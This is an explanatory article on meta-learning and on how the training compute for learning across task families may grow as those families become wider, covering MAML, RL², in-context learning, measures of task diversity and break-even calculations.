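# Meta-learning across task families: why greater breadth may demand much more compute

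## Learning to learn, transfer learning and multi-task training

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the training of a machine-learning system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. A task is one learning problem with its own data or simulated world and its own measure of success, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs or finding the exit of a particular maze. A task family is a set of tasks with a rule for sampling from it, such as all mazes of a given size, each equally likely. Training across a family takes more computation than training on one member, and the amount needed may rise steeply as the family gets wider, meaning as its tasks differ more from one another. Nobody knows how steeply in general, or how wide a family would have to be before a machine trained on it learned new things the way people do.

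Interest in meta-learning comes from how much more slowly machines learn than people. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted in *RL²* that the best systems for Atari video games at that time needed tens of thousands of rounds per game, or nearly 40 days of continuous play, while the human player in the comparison needed two hours. They attributed the difference largely to the person's prior knowledge, which the machine has to build from scratch. Meta-learning is an attempt to supply that knowledge by training on other tasks.

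### Parameters, rewards and FLOP

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly (the list of these values is the gradient), then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. A training run repeats this update many thousands or millions of times on fresh batches of data.

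Reinforcement learning is for problems where nobody supplies the right answers. An agent acts in an environment, which responds and returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The agent sees the track, chooses a direction and a speed, and gets a reward of one for reaching the finish and zero otherwise. One race is an episode. The agent learns only about the actions it tries, so it must spend some time exploring.

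Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb for language models is 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and computing the gradient takes roughly twice that, or 4 more. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The rule omits some of the computation on very long inputs and, in reinforcement learning, the compute used to run the environment and generate the agent's experience.

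### What each kind of training promises

Hoppmann and Scholz point out that if a network has learned to tell cats from dogs, its test scores on new pictures of cats and dogs give no information about whether it could tell cats from horses.

Multi-task training would train one network on several of these problems at once, such as telling cats from dogs and cows from sheep. Success means performing well on new pictures from those same problems. The network may also turn out to be good with horses, but the procedure neither trains nor tests it for that.

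Transfer learning starts from the finished cat-and-dog network and continues training it on horses, a step called fine-tuning. The network should need far fewer horse pictures than a new one would, since it already detects ears and muzzles. Language models are the most familiar case today, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their whole training pipeline as an elaborate, multi-phase transfer scheme. Transfer often works well, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) reports that, in experiments with simulated running robots, a controller pretrained on all the tasks and then fine-tuned sometimes did worse than one that started from random parameters.

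In meta-learning, the training score measures how well the system learns. For example, each round of training might pick a few animals, show the system a handful of labelled pictures of each, and score it on other pictures of the same animals. This should lead to fast learning on held-out tasks, which belong to the same family but were not used in training. There is no guarantee that it will do so on out-of-family tasks, such as sorting X-rays, which the rule for sampling training tasks could not have produced, so the two cases need separate tests.

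### The objective as a nested problem

Zucchet, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *A contrastive rule for meta-learning*, write the meta-learning problem in a compact form that covers most of the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\left[L^{\text{eval}}_{\tau}(\phi^{*}_{\theta,\tau},\, \theta)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^{*}_{\theta,\tau} \in \arg\min_{\phi} L^{\text{learn}}_{\tau}(\phi,\, \theta)$$

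The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $\tau$ is one task, and $p(\tau)$ is the rule for sampling tasks from the family. $L^{\text{learn}}_{\tau}$ is the loss on the examples the system learns from in that task. The inner parameters $\phi$ are whatever changes during this learning, and $\arg\min$ selects the values that minimize this loss, so $\phi^{*}_{\theta,\tau}$ is the end state of learning task $\tau$. On the left, $L^{\text{eval}}_{\tau}$ is the loss of that end state on fresh examples from the same task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks from the family. The outer parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the system learns any single task, and $\min_{\theta}$ is the search for values that minimize the average. Learning within a task is the inner loop, and the slower search over $\theta$ is the outer loop.

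Without separate evaluation data, a system could score perfectly by storing the examples it had just seen. The formula is idealised, because real learners stop after a limited number of steps, well short of the true minimum in $\phi$.

In the same notation, multi-task training solves $\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}[L_{\tau}(\theta)]$, which has no $\phi$ and so no inner learning to improve. Transfer learning has a second stage in which parameters adapt to a new task, but the first stage does not optimize $\theta$ for this adaptation.

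Learning to learn is a much older idea than the current methods. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis dealt with systems that learn how to learn, and Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt's 1998 volume *Learning to Learn* collected the field's work. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, on a series of related functions. The trained network could then improve on new functions without changing its weights. In November 2016 Duan's group and Jane Wang's group at DeepMind each applied that design to reinforcement learning, and in 2017 Finn's group introduced a method based on gradient descent.

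### MAML: learning a starting point

That 2017 method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop. The outer loop learns only the initial weights, $\theta$. One version of the procedure runs as follows.

1. Set $\theta$ at random.
2. Sample a batch of tasks from the family.
3. For each task, take $K$ examples and make one gradient step from the shared starting point: $\phi_{\tau} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L^{\text{learn}}_{\tau}(\theta)$.
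4. Measure the loss of each adapted network $\phi_{\tau}$ on new examples from its own task.
5. Move the starting point so as to lower the sum of those losses: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_{\theta} \sum_{\tau} L^{\text{eval}}_{\tau}(\phi_{\tau})$, where $\beta$ is the outer step size. Discard the adapted networks and go back to step 2.

Step 5 differentiates through the update in step 3 to measure how changing the starting point would alter the loss after the inner step. This differentiation takes extra computation.

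Finn and colleagues compared MAML with plain pretraining on a toy family of sine waves whose height and phase vary from task to task. They trained a small network with MAML, using ten points per wave and a single inner step, and pretrained an identical network on all the waves together before fine-tuning it. The pretrained network failed when given only a few points from a new wave. The same input has different outputs on different waves, so without information about which wave an input came from, the network could do no better in pretraining than predict something like an average. The MAML network adapted from five points. Even when all five lay in one half of the input range, it predicted the other half about right, so it had learned that these curves repeat.

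It is debatable how far MAML's adaptation amounts to a new ability to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a later analysis in which the early layers of MAML-trained networks hardly changed during adaptation. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from good general-purpose features, which transfer learning also provides. MAML also assumes that the best parameters for the different tasks are close enough together to be reached from a single starting point in a few steps, which Hoppmann and Scholz call a rather strong assumption.

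### Memory-based meta-learning

The other approach does without gradient descent in the inner loop. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, the network has a hidden state, a block of numbers that it rewrites at every step and that serves as its memory. Training goes like this:

1. Sample an environment from the family, for instance a maze, and clear the hidden state.
2. Let the agent play several episodes in that same maze. At each step the network receives what it sees, its last action, the reward that followed, and a flag marking whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next.
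3. Use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that total reward over all the episodes goes up.
4. Sample a new maze, clear the hidden state and repeat.

Step 3 counts reward over the agent's whole stay in the maze, which is its inner lifetime. The agent therefore gains by searching in the first episode and walking straight to the target in later ones, a strategy it learns without anyone programming it in. After training, the weights stay fixed, and all further learning consists of changes in the hidden state. In the nested formula, $\theta$ is the weights and $\phi$ is the contents of memory. There is no explicit inner loss to minimise, because the weights determine how memory changes with experience.

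Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested this on two-armed bandits, which are pairs of slot machines with unknown odds. Their network trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, each with a new pair of machines. They then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more pairs. It lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance, as expected if it learns from past rewards held in memory.

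The weak point seems to be the outer loop. With 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, the RL² agent collected a total reward of 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched the index. The network could therefore represent a better learning procedure than the outer loop's reinforcement learning had found.

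### In-context learning has the same form

A language model learns during training to predict the next token. After training, a user can prompt it with a few English words and their French translations, followed by another English word, and get that word's translation without any change to the model's parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calls this in-context learning and defines it as the inner loop of meta-learning.

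The parallel with RL² is close. Gradient descent on a huge body of text is the outer loop and sets the weights. The inner loop runs while the model processes the prompt, and the intermediate results that it has computed for earlier tokens, which it consults at each later one, take the place of the hidden state. A new prompt clears them. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with instructions alone, 84.0 with one worked example and 85.0 with several, though on some other tasks the examples left it struggling. (Usage is not uniform. *Agentic Large Language Models* labels the loops the other way round, with the pretrained model as the inner one.)

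The task family is harder to identify, because nobody specified one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, note that the usual text collections contain very few passages that give worked examples followed by a question. Any tasks the model trains on are mostly implicit in ordinary prose. Even so, *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) found that GPT-3 did about as well as Bayesian linear regression, a textbook statistical method, on numerical regression problems given in its prompt.

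### Three slopes

That kind of success can come about in two different ways, which a small example can distinguish. Suppose the task family is the lines $y = wx$ with any slope $w$ between 0 and 5, but training includes only the slopes 1, 2 and 3. The model then sees two points from a new line with $w = 2.5$, $(1, 2.5)$ and $(2, 5)$, and has to predict $y$ at $x = 4$, where the right answer is 10.

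One possible model has stored the three slopes and picks whichever fits best. Here 2 and 3 fit equally well, so it answers 8 or 12, and more points from the line would not break the tie. Another model has learned to learn, which the first has not. It estimates the slope from the points by least squares, getting $(1 \times 2.5 + 2 \times 5)/(1^2 + 2^2) = 2.5$, and answers 10.

A subtler memoriser could average the known slopes, weighting each by how well it fits. It would pass the test with a slope of 2.5 by accident, because 2.5 is midway between 2 and 3, but it would fail with a slope of 4. The table gives each model's prediction at $x = 4$, given points at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The averages assume a noise variance of 0.25 and are rounded.

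| Rule behind the points | True value | Nearest known slope | Weighted average of known slopes | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 2.5x$ | 10 | 8 or 12 | 10 | 10 |
| $y = 4x$ | 16 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| $y = x^2$ | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |

The last row shows an out-of-family task. The estimating model has learned how to learn lines, so it fits a straight line to the curve and does slightly worse than the memorisers.

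Raventós and colleagues study the full-sized version of this problem, with eight slopes per task and up to 16 noisy examples in the prompt. Their memoriser is the weighted average, and their estimator is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) explains both as the same Bayesian calculation under different assumptions. The memoriser allows only the slopes seen in training, while the estimator allows any slope but treats those near zero as more likely.

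The training loss favours the memoriser. If every training line has slope 1, 2 or 3 and the points are noisy, a model that uses only those slopes will predict better than one that estimates each slope afresh. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the networks that handled new tasks well had a training loss somewhat above the minimum. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied the same regression problem with kernel machines, which are simpler learners that can be analysed exactly. With the set of tasks held fixed, adding training data first lowered the error on new tasks close to the estimator's, then raised it back to the memoriser's.

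## What makes one task family wider than another

The family of lines $y = wx$ could become wider in several ways. Training could cover 300 slopes instead of three, which raises the number of distinct tasks. The slopes could run from 0 to 500 instead of 0 to 5, which extends the range of a parameter. Parabolas and sine waves could join the lines, which adds kinds of rule. Width can also mean the distance between the training tasks and the test tasks. For example, training on slopes of 1, 2 and 3 prepares a system well for a slope of 2.5, less well for 4, and badly for $y = x^2$.

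A family can be wide in one of these senses and narrow in another. For example, a model that has learned to estimate slopes gains little from training on a 300th slope, and it won't learn to fit parabolas however many slopes it trains on.

A short rulebook can also generate a large number of tasks. Suppose a game designer writes 100 rules, which fit on a few pages, and makes each task an ordered list of 20 of them, with repeats allowed. That gives $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ tasks.

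### Simulated worlds, video games and web text

XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, has over $10^{40}$ possible tasks, all built from one language of goals and rules in which, for example, two objects that touch can turn into a third. A family of a few dozen Atari games has far fewer tasks, but no common set of rules generates them. In one game the player steers a ship among asteroids, and in another the player bounces a ball off a bat.

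| Task family | Number of tasks | Range of settings | Kinds of rule | Distance to later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLand 2.0 | Over $10^{40}$ | Wide (layouts, objects, goals) | One rule language | Small within the language, large outside it |
| A few dozen Atari games | A few dozen | Narrow | Nearly one per game | Unclear, as no rule generates the next game |
| Web text | Unknown | Unknown | Very many | Often small for tasks that people write about |
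| All computable tasks | Infinite | Unlimited | Everything a program can express | None in principle, large in practice for rare programs |

XLand has about 38 orders of magnitude more tasks than the Atari collection, but the Atari games probably have more kinds of rules. To call either family wider, we would have to decide how many XLand tasks add as much breadth as one new game, and there is no accepted way to do that.

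The width of web text is even harder to measure, because nobody can list its tasks. Translating from French and from Spanish could count as one task or two, and the total changes enormously with such choices.

Even the number of kinds of rule depends on the level of description. Every Atari game is a program for the same processor, so in that sense the games share a single rule language too. Allowing any program in that language gives the family of all computable tasks, meaning every task whose data some program can generate.

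### All computable tasks and the no-free-lunch theorem

The family of all possible labellings of a set of inputs looks like the widest anyone could train on, but a well-known result seems to show that training on it would be pointless. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version with a short proof. Each input in a finite set has one correct label out of $|Y|$ possible ones, and a learner sees the labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner has the same error rate on the unseen inputs, $(|Y|-1)/|Y|$, which is what random guessing would achieve.

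There are 16 ways to label four inputs when each can take one of two labels. If a task family includes them all, two labellings remain possible after the learner has seen three labels, and they differ only on the fourth input. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so any learner's error on that input averages 50% across the two.

The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, so, as Lattimore and Hutter put it, a thousand years of blue skies would leave green just as likely as blue tomorrow. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates this assumption in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so uniformly random data are almost always noise. Real data are more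 compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of many tables far below the size of a direct encoding. They also arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images, and networks designed for photographs still generalised on them. Apparently unrelated tasks can therefore share a good deal of structure, which is one reason why a wide family might take less compute to learn than its breadth suggests.

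So the theorem does not rule out a family that contains every task, provided that simple tasks carry more weight. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the ideal learner for such a family. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. If the shortest program for the true source has $K$ bits, the total squared error of its predictions is at most $K \ln 2$, even over an endless sequence. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly. The error bound also assumes that the learner sees the right answer after each guess. For learning from a fixed set of labelled examples, Lattimore and Hutter first prove that some learner does better than chance, a result they call "extremely weak". They then show that an idealised learner that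 picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples does well on all structured problems when the examples are good, for instance a random selection.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to bring ordinary networks closer to this ideal by meta-learning. They built a seven-instruction universal Turing machine, a computer that can in principle run any program. They generated random programs, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. Each program was one task, and the network had to predict every symbol from the ones before it. Training used 64 million sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128.

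Larger networks generally predicted better, and longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, became only slightly more accurate.

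That is a modest gain from a family that contains everything computable within its limits on time and memory. A likely explanation is the way programs are sampled. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but it is extremely unlikely to. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that language models train on text written by people, which matches the tasks people want done much better than the output of random programs does. A family's width depends on both which tasks it contains and how often each one comes up. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the sampler can favour some programs over others without losing universality, and with their machine a non-uniform sampler produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs.

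How badly can a network do on rare tasks when its average performance is nearly perfect? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work this out for a network whose average training loss is within $\eta$ bits of the best possible. On a task that makes up a fraction $w$ of the training mix, the ideal predictor's total squared error is of order $\log_2(1/w)$. The network's can be of order

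$$\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}.$$

Take a task with $w = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\eta = 0.01$. The first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. Suppose the opening symbols identify the task, and the network then guesses at random for the next 10,500 symbols. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, but the task is so rare that the average loss rises by only 0.01 bits. The extra squared error, averaged over the whole family, is at most 0.007, so a benchmark that sampled tasks in the same proportions would barely reveal the failure.

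Li and Teng constructed this bad predictor deliberately, and real training may not produce one. They propose training more on the rare tasks that matter. If the task's share rose to one in a hundred and $\eta$ stayed the same, the second term would fall from about 10,500 to 1. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and they report checking them.

### The diversity coefficient

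Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity*, proposed a single number for the width of a benchmark. Their diversity coefficient is the average distance between two tasks drawn at random:

$$\text{div}(B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1, \tau_2}\left[d\big(f_1^{*}(\tau_1),\, f_2^{*}(\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $B$ is the benchmark, $f_1^{*}$ and $f_2^{*}$ are the best internal representations for solving the tasks $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and $d$ measures how different they are, from 0 to 1. Each representation, often called an embedding, is a list of numbers that stands for the task. Nobody knows the best representations, so Miranda and colleagues use a single fixed network instead. They sample two tasks, feed the images from each through the network, compare the activations, and average over many pairs.

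Miranda and colleagues computed the diversity coefficient for MiniImageNet, a standard benchmark in which a typical task is to tell five classes of photograph apart after seeing five examples of each. They tried three networks, two layers of each and four distance measures, and all 24 results were within about one ten-millionth of zero. On the same benchmark, MAML and a transfer-learning method both reached 60% accuracy. They conjecture that meta-learning and transfer learning perform equally well when diversity is zero because there is nothing to learn about how to learn.

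One benchmark can't establish a correlation, and its average of exactly zero looks more like a failure of the measure than a property of the pictures. MiniImageNet tasks involve different objects, and even a network with random weights should respond a little differently to different photographs. The zero therefore shouldn't be treated as an established value for the benchmark.

The coefficient has other limitations. As computed here, it uses only the inputs, not the labels, so for the family of lines it would be zero whatever the slopes if every task used the same values of $x$. It also depends on the choice of network and does not measure the distance to later tasks.

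The average distance between tasks also doesn't show how the tasks are distributed. If tasks are points on a line, the average distance between two random tasks is 0.5 both when half of them sit at 0 and half at 1, and when they are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. The first family could consist of two tasks and the second of millions, and they would need quite different learners.

### More trajectories, more tasks or more worlds

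Engineers who train language-model agents need a practical version of these distinctions because "scaling environments" now means several things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) separates those meanings by what changes. Take an agent that books flights on a simulated website.

- Trajectory scaling collects more or better records of the agent's attempts at the same bookings.
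- Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions, such as a return trip or a lower budget, while the website works as before.
- Environment scaling adds worlds with different rules, for instance a site with other controls, or one on which seats sell out while the agent is searching.

The position paper argues that agents need experience in new worlds to cope with new rules, and that more experience in a fixed world is no substitute. Later sections cover the evidence for this claim, along with the training results.

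To decide whether two worlds really differ, Zhang and colleagues define a behavioural distance:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

$E$ and $E'$ are the two worlds, and $\pi$ is a way of behaving, chosen from a set $\Pi$. The record $z_{1:H}$ holds everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback over $H$ steps. $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\sup$ takes the largest difference over all behaviours in $\Pi$. Two programs with different code but the same responses are at distance zero, so they count as the same world.

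Whether two worlds count as separate depends on $H$ and $\Pi$. If two mazes differ only in a door that opens after 1,000 steps, a 100-step test won't distinguish them. The distance between pairs of worlds also doesn't determine how wide a whole family is. Many XLand tasks count as separate worlds by this definition, because they differ in which objects turn into which others and so in how the world responds, yet one short language generates them all.

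### Distance from the training tasks

Even a learner with an ideal preference for simple rules can fail if its training examples are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labelling the 16 four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, by their first bit. If a learner is trained on only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. The learner would probably find the right rule from a random sample.

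Something similar happens with whole tasks. In *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026) studied networks that detect earthquake signals in five seconds of noisy recording. They made 243 tasks by combining three possible values for each of five simulator settings ($3^5 = 243$). To measure how similar the tasks were, they trained a separate network on each one and compared the networks' internal activations. Networks trained on more similar tasks did better on each other's data.

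Myren and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing training tasks for meta-learning. One gave every task an equal chance, while the other favoured diversity by giving equal weight to each branch of a tree of similar tasks, so that near-duplicates came up less often. Diverse sampling did worse on held-back simulated tasks, which they had chosen to be unlike the training tasks, but better on real earthquake recordings. In both cases, the method that made the training data more like the test data did better. This is evidence that similarity between training and test data mattered more than diversity, though it rests on two test sets and one simulator, and they did not vary the number of training tasks.

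Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They trained 430 models of four common types (multilayer perceptrons, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers) with an extension of MAML that also learns the step sizes. In one experiment, each task was to learn from noisy examples the remainder when a whole number from 0 to 99 is divided by a fixed $m$. In one version, the networks trained on odd values of $m$ up to 39 and were tested on even values up to 40. In the other, they trained on 1 to 20 and were tested on 21 to 40. Both versions have 20 training tasks and the same kind of rule.

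With odd and even values, the mean squared error on new tasks was between 0.8 and 2.5. In the second version it was between 52 and 113, although the error on the training values stayed below 0.3. Always guessing each function's average would give an error of about 80. Every type of network failed, even when the examples covered all 100 numbers. In that case, networks with random starting weights did better after a single gradient step than the meta-trained ones. Plots of one LSTM's predictions suggest why. The curves resembled those from training, despite clear evidence of a different function.

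The failure was much milder on handwritten characters. A convolutional network trained on 30 alphabets recognised new characters with 94.9% accuracy. Training on five European alphabets gave 94.8%, but training on 12 ancient ones gave only 89.8%, despite the larger number. For transformers, the corresponding figures were 89.6%, 89.6% and 55.4%.

It is hard to say exactly what a claim such as "doubling the width of a family takes four times the compute" means. In XLand, one extra setting with two values would double the number of tasks, while doubling the number of Atari games would mean writing several dozen new ones. No agreed measure puts both changes on the same scale, so there is no numerical answer to how wide a family needs to be.

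## How width can multiply training compute

Nobody can put a single number on the width of a task family, but the compute needed to train on one breaks down into a few factors. For a memory-based learner such as RL², it is roughly

$$C = 6N \times T \times M$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of steps in each inner lifetime and $M$ is the number of lifetimes. The first factor, $6N$, is the rule of thumb for FLOP per training step. Because the factors multiply, a wider family that raises each of them moderately can raise the total a great deal.

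Running the environments also uses compute. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measure this compute as $N_e$, the number of parameters in a model that uses as much per step as the environment. For a model with $N$ parameters, the total compute over $E$ steps of experience is then proportional to $(N + N_e)E$. They conclude that it is usually inefficient to train a model that uses much less compute per step than its environment, at least when training from scratch.

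### More lifetimes, longer lifetimes and larger models

For each update, the outer loop samples some tasks and uses their gradient to estimate the average gradient over the whole family. If the tasks would change the weights in different ways, the estimate is noisier. Hilton and colleagues point out that a larger batch can exactly offset this noise, and that a gradient with four times the variance needs a batch four times as large. A wide family can therefore need more lifetimes per update. This is separate from the number of distinct tasks the learner needs, which the next section covers.

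Some lifetimes also provide no training signal. GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If eight attempts all fail or all succeed, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens to fewer than 1% of groups when each attempt has a 50% chance of success, but to 92% when the chance is 1% or 99%, so getting a useful group takes about 13 times as many attempts. For any given model, a wide family is likely to include more tasks at these extremes.

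*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A small language model trained with GRPO succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four steps and 53.5% of those that need more than seven. During training, fewer than 27% of attempts succeeded fully, and the paper counts the rest as giving no learning signal. This may understate the value of failures, since a failed attempt still provides a comparison for a successful one at the same task. The paper's method rewards partial progress, which raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7% to 82.0%. Automatic curricula, which choose tasks of suitable difficulty, can also reduce the number of wasted attempts.

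Lifetimes may also need to be longer. In the RL² mazes, a good learner may not stand out from a bad one until the second episode. If every lifetime ended after the first, training would not reward remembering the target. In harder tasks, the difference can take many more steps to appear. Longer lifetimes also make it harder to work out which early actions led to a late reward (the credit assignment problem), so $M$ may rise along with $T$.

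Finally, one network has to hold all the strategies the task family requires. A network just large enough to learn its way around mazes would probably need more parameters to handle slot machines equally well. In an ordinary network, those parameters add computation to every step, including steps in mazes. Mixture-of-experts models avoid part of this extra computation by using only some of their parameters at a time.

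### Differentiating through the inner loop

The formula above needs an adjustment for methods like MAML, which differentiate through the inner loop. As Zucchet and colleagues explain, the standard method stores the parameters after every inner step and then works backwards through them. Because each inner step uses a gradient, differentiating through it requires second derivatives. The extra arithmetic is usually a small multiple of the inner loop's own arithmetic, but memory use grows with every step. For a network of $10^8$ parameters at four bytes each, 1,000 inner steps would take 400 gigabytes for the parameters alone.

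Implicit differentiation avoids this storage by using only the end point of learning. However, its formula contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For the same network, that matrix has $10^{16}$ entries, so practical versions approximate the inverse.

Zucchet and colleagues propose learning each task twice, the second time with a little of the evaluation loss added, and comparing the two end states. This roughly doubles the compute for the inner loop and needs no second derivatives. They used it to learn how strongly to penalise each weight of a network that classifies small photographs. The network reached 66.9% accuracy on test images, compared with 65.4% for a truncated version of the standard method and 60.1% without meta-learning. That experiment had only one task, so it did not test the effect of width. Width should affect the overhead mainly by changing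 the number of inner steps.

### An illustration

As an invented example, suppose a memory-based learner has $10^8$ parameters, so each training step takes about $6 \times 10^8$ FLOP. It trains for $10^7$ lifetimes of 1,000 steps. A wider family needs ten times as many lifetimes, each ten times as long, and a model three times as large. Each environment step takes $6 \times 10^8$ FLOP in both cases.

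| | Narrow family | Wider family | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | $10^8$ | $3 \times 10^8$ | 3 |
| Steps per lifetime | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Lifetimes | $10^7$ | $10^8$ | 10 |
| FLOP to train the model | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ | 300 |
| FLOP to run the environments | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | 100 |
| Total FLOP | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 200 |

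Total compute grows less than 300-fold because a larger model does not increase the compute needed to run the environment. If the wider family also needed more detailed simulations, the multiplier could exceed 300.

### Which factors have to grow

Adding tasks doesn't automatically cause any of these increases, since extra slopes cost almost nothing to a learner that can already estimate them.

A lifetime must be long enough for the learner to tell which task it faces. Identifying one of three equally likely tasks takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, and identifying one of 300 takes 8.2. If each step provided only a yes or a no, a hundred times as many tasks would add about seven steps. Identifying one of the $10^{40}$ tasks in XLand would take only 133 bits. The minimum lifetime therefore has to rise with the number of tasks that require different behaviour, but only slowly, and a lifetime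 of 1,000 steps may already be well above it.

A stronger reason for long lifetimes is that some tasks take a long time to learn even after the learner has identified them. But only those tasks need the extra steps. If a tenth of the lifetimes last 10,000 steps and the rest last 1,000, the average is 1,900 steps, so training takes 1.9 times as much compute as it would if every lifetime lasted 1,000.

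The learner needs more training when new tasks follow rules it can't infer from the old ones. It also needs a larger network once the current one has no spare capacity. But using separate networks limits how steeply training compute must rise. Ten unrelated kinds of task could each have their own network, and if each took $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to train, all ten would take $6 \times 10^{19}$. That is one-thirtieth of the training compute for the wider family in the table, though the system would also need a way to recognise which kind of task it had been given.

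That limit can still be enormous when there are many kinds of task. For example, ten features with three options each make 59,049 combinations, each of which might need its own strategy. Separate networks also wouldn't help with a new kind of task, and handling new kinds may be the reason for training on a wide family.

The other sources of extra compute are less fundamental. The number of wasted lifetimes may grow with width, depending on how engineers choose tasks and rewards. The compute used to simulate environments has to grow only if the total number of steps does, or if the new worlds take more compute per step.

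### When meta-training pays for itself

A high cost can still be worthwhile if the system goes on to learn many tasks cheaply. Let $C_m$ be the cost of meta-training once, $c_a$ the cost of adapting to each new task, and $c_s$ the cost of training a network from scratch on one task. For $n$ future tasks, meta-training is cheaper when $C_m + n c_a < n c_s$, which gives

$$n > \frac{C_m}{c_s - c_a}.$$

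For the narrow family, $C_m = 6 \times 10^{18}$ if we leave out the environments. If training from scratch takes $10^7$ steps with a network of the same size, then $c_s = 6 \times 10^{15}$. The meta-trained network adapts within 1,000 steps, and since its weights stay fixed, each step takes only 2 FLOP per parameter, so $c_a = 2 \times 10^{11}$. The break-even point is about 1,000 tasks.

The break-even number for the wider family is about 300,000 tasks if $c_s$ stays the same. If the wider family's tasks are harder and take ten times as many steps to learn from scratch, it falls to about 30,000. A wider family also covers more of the tasks that might come up, so a higher break-even number does not necessarily make it a worse use of compute.

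This calculation assumes that the meta-trained network succeeds on every task. If it succeeds on only a fraction $q$ of tasks and the rest need training from scratch, the condition becomes $n > C_m/(q c_s - c_a)$. At $q = 0.5$, meta-training on the narrow family saves compute only after about 2,000 tasks. For out-of-family tasks, $q$ could be close to zero, so meta-training might never save compute.

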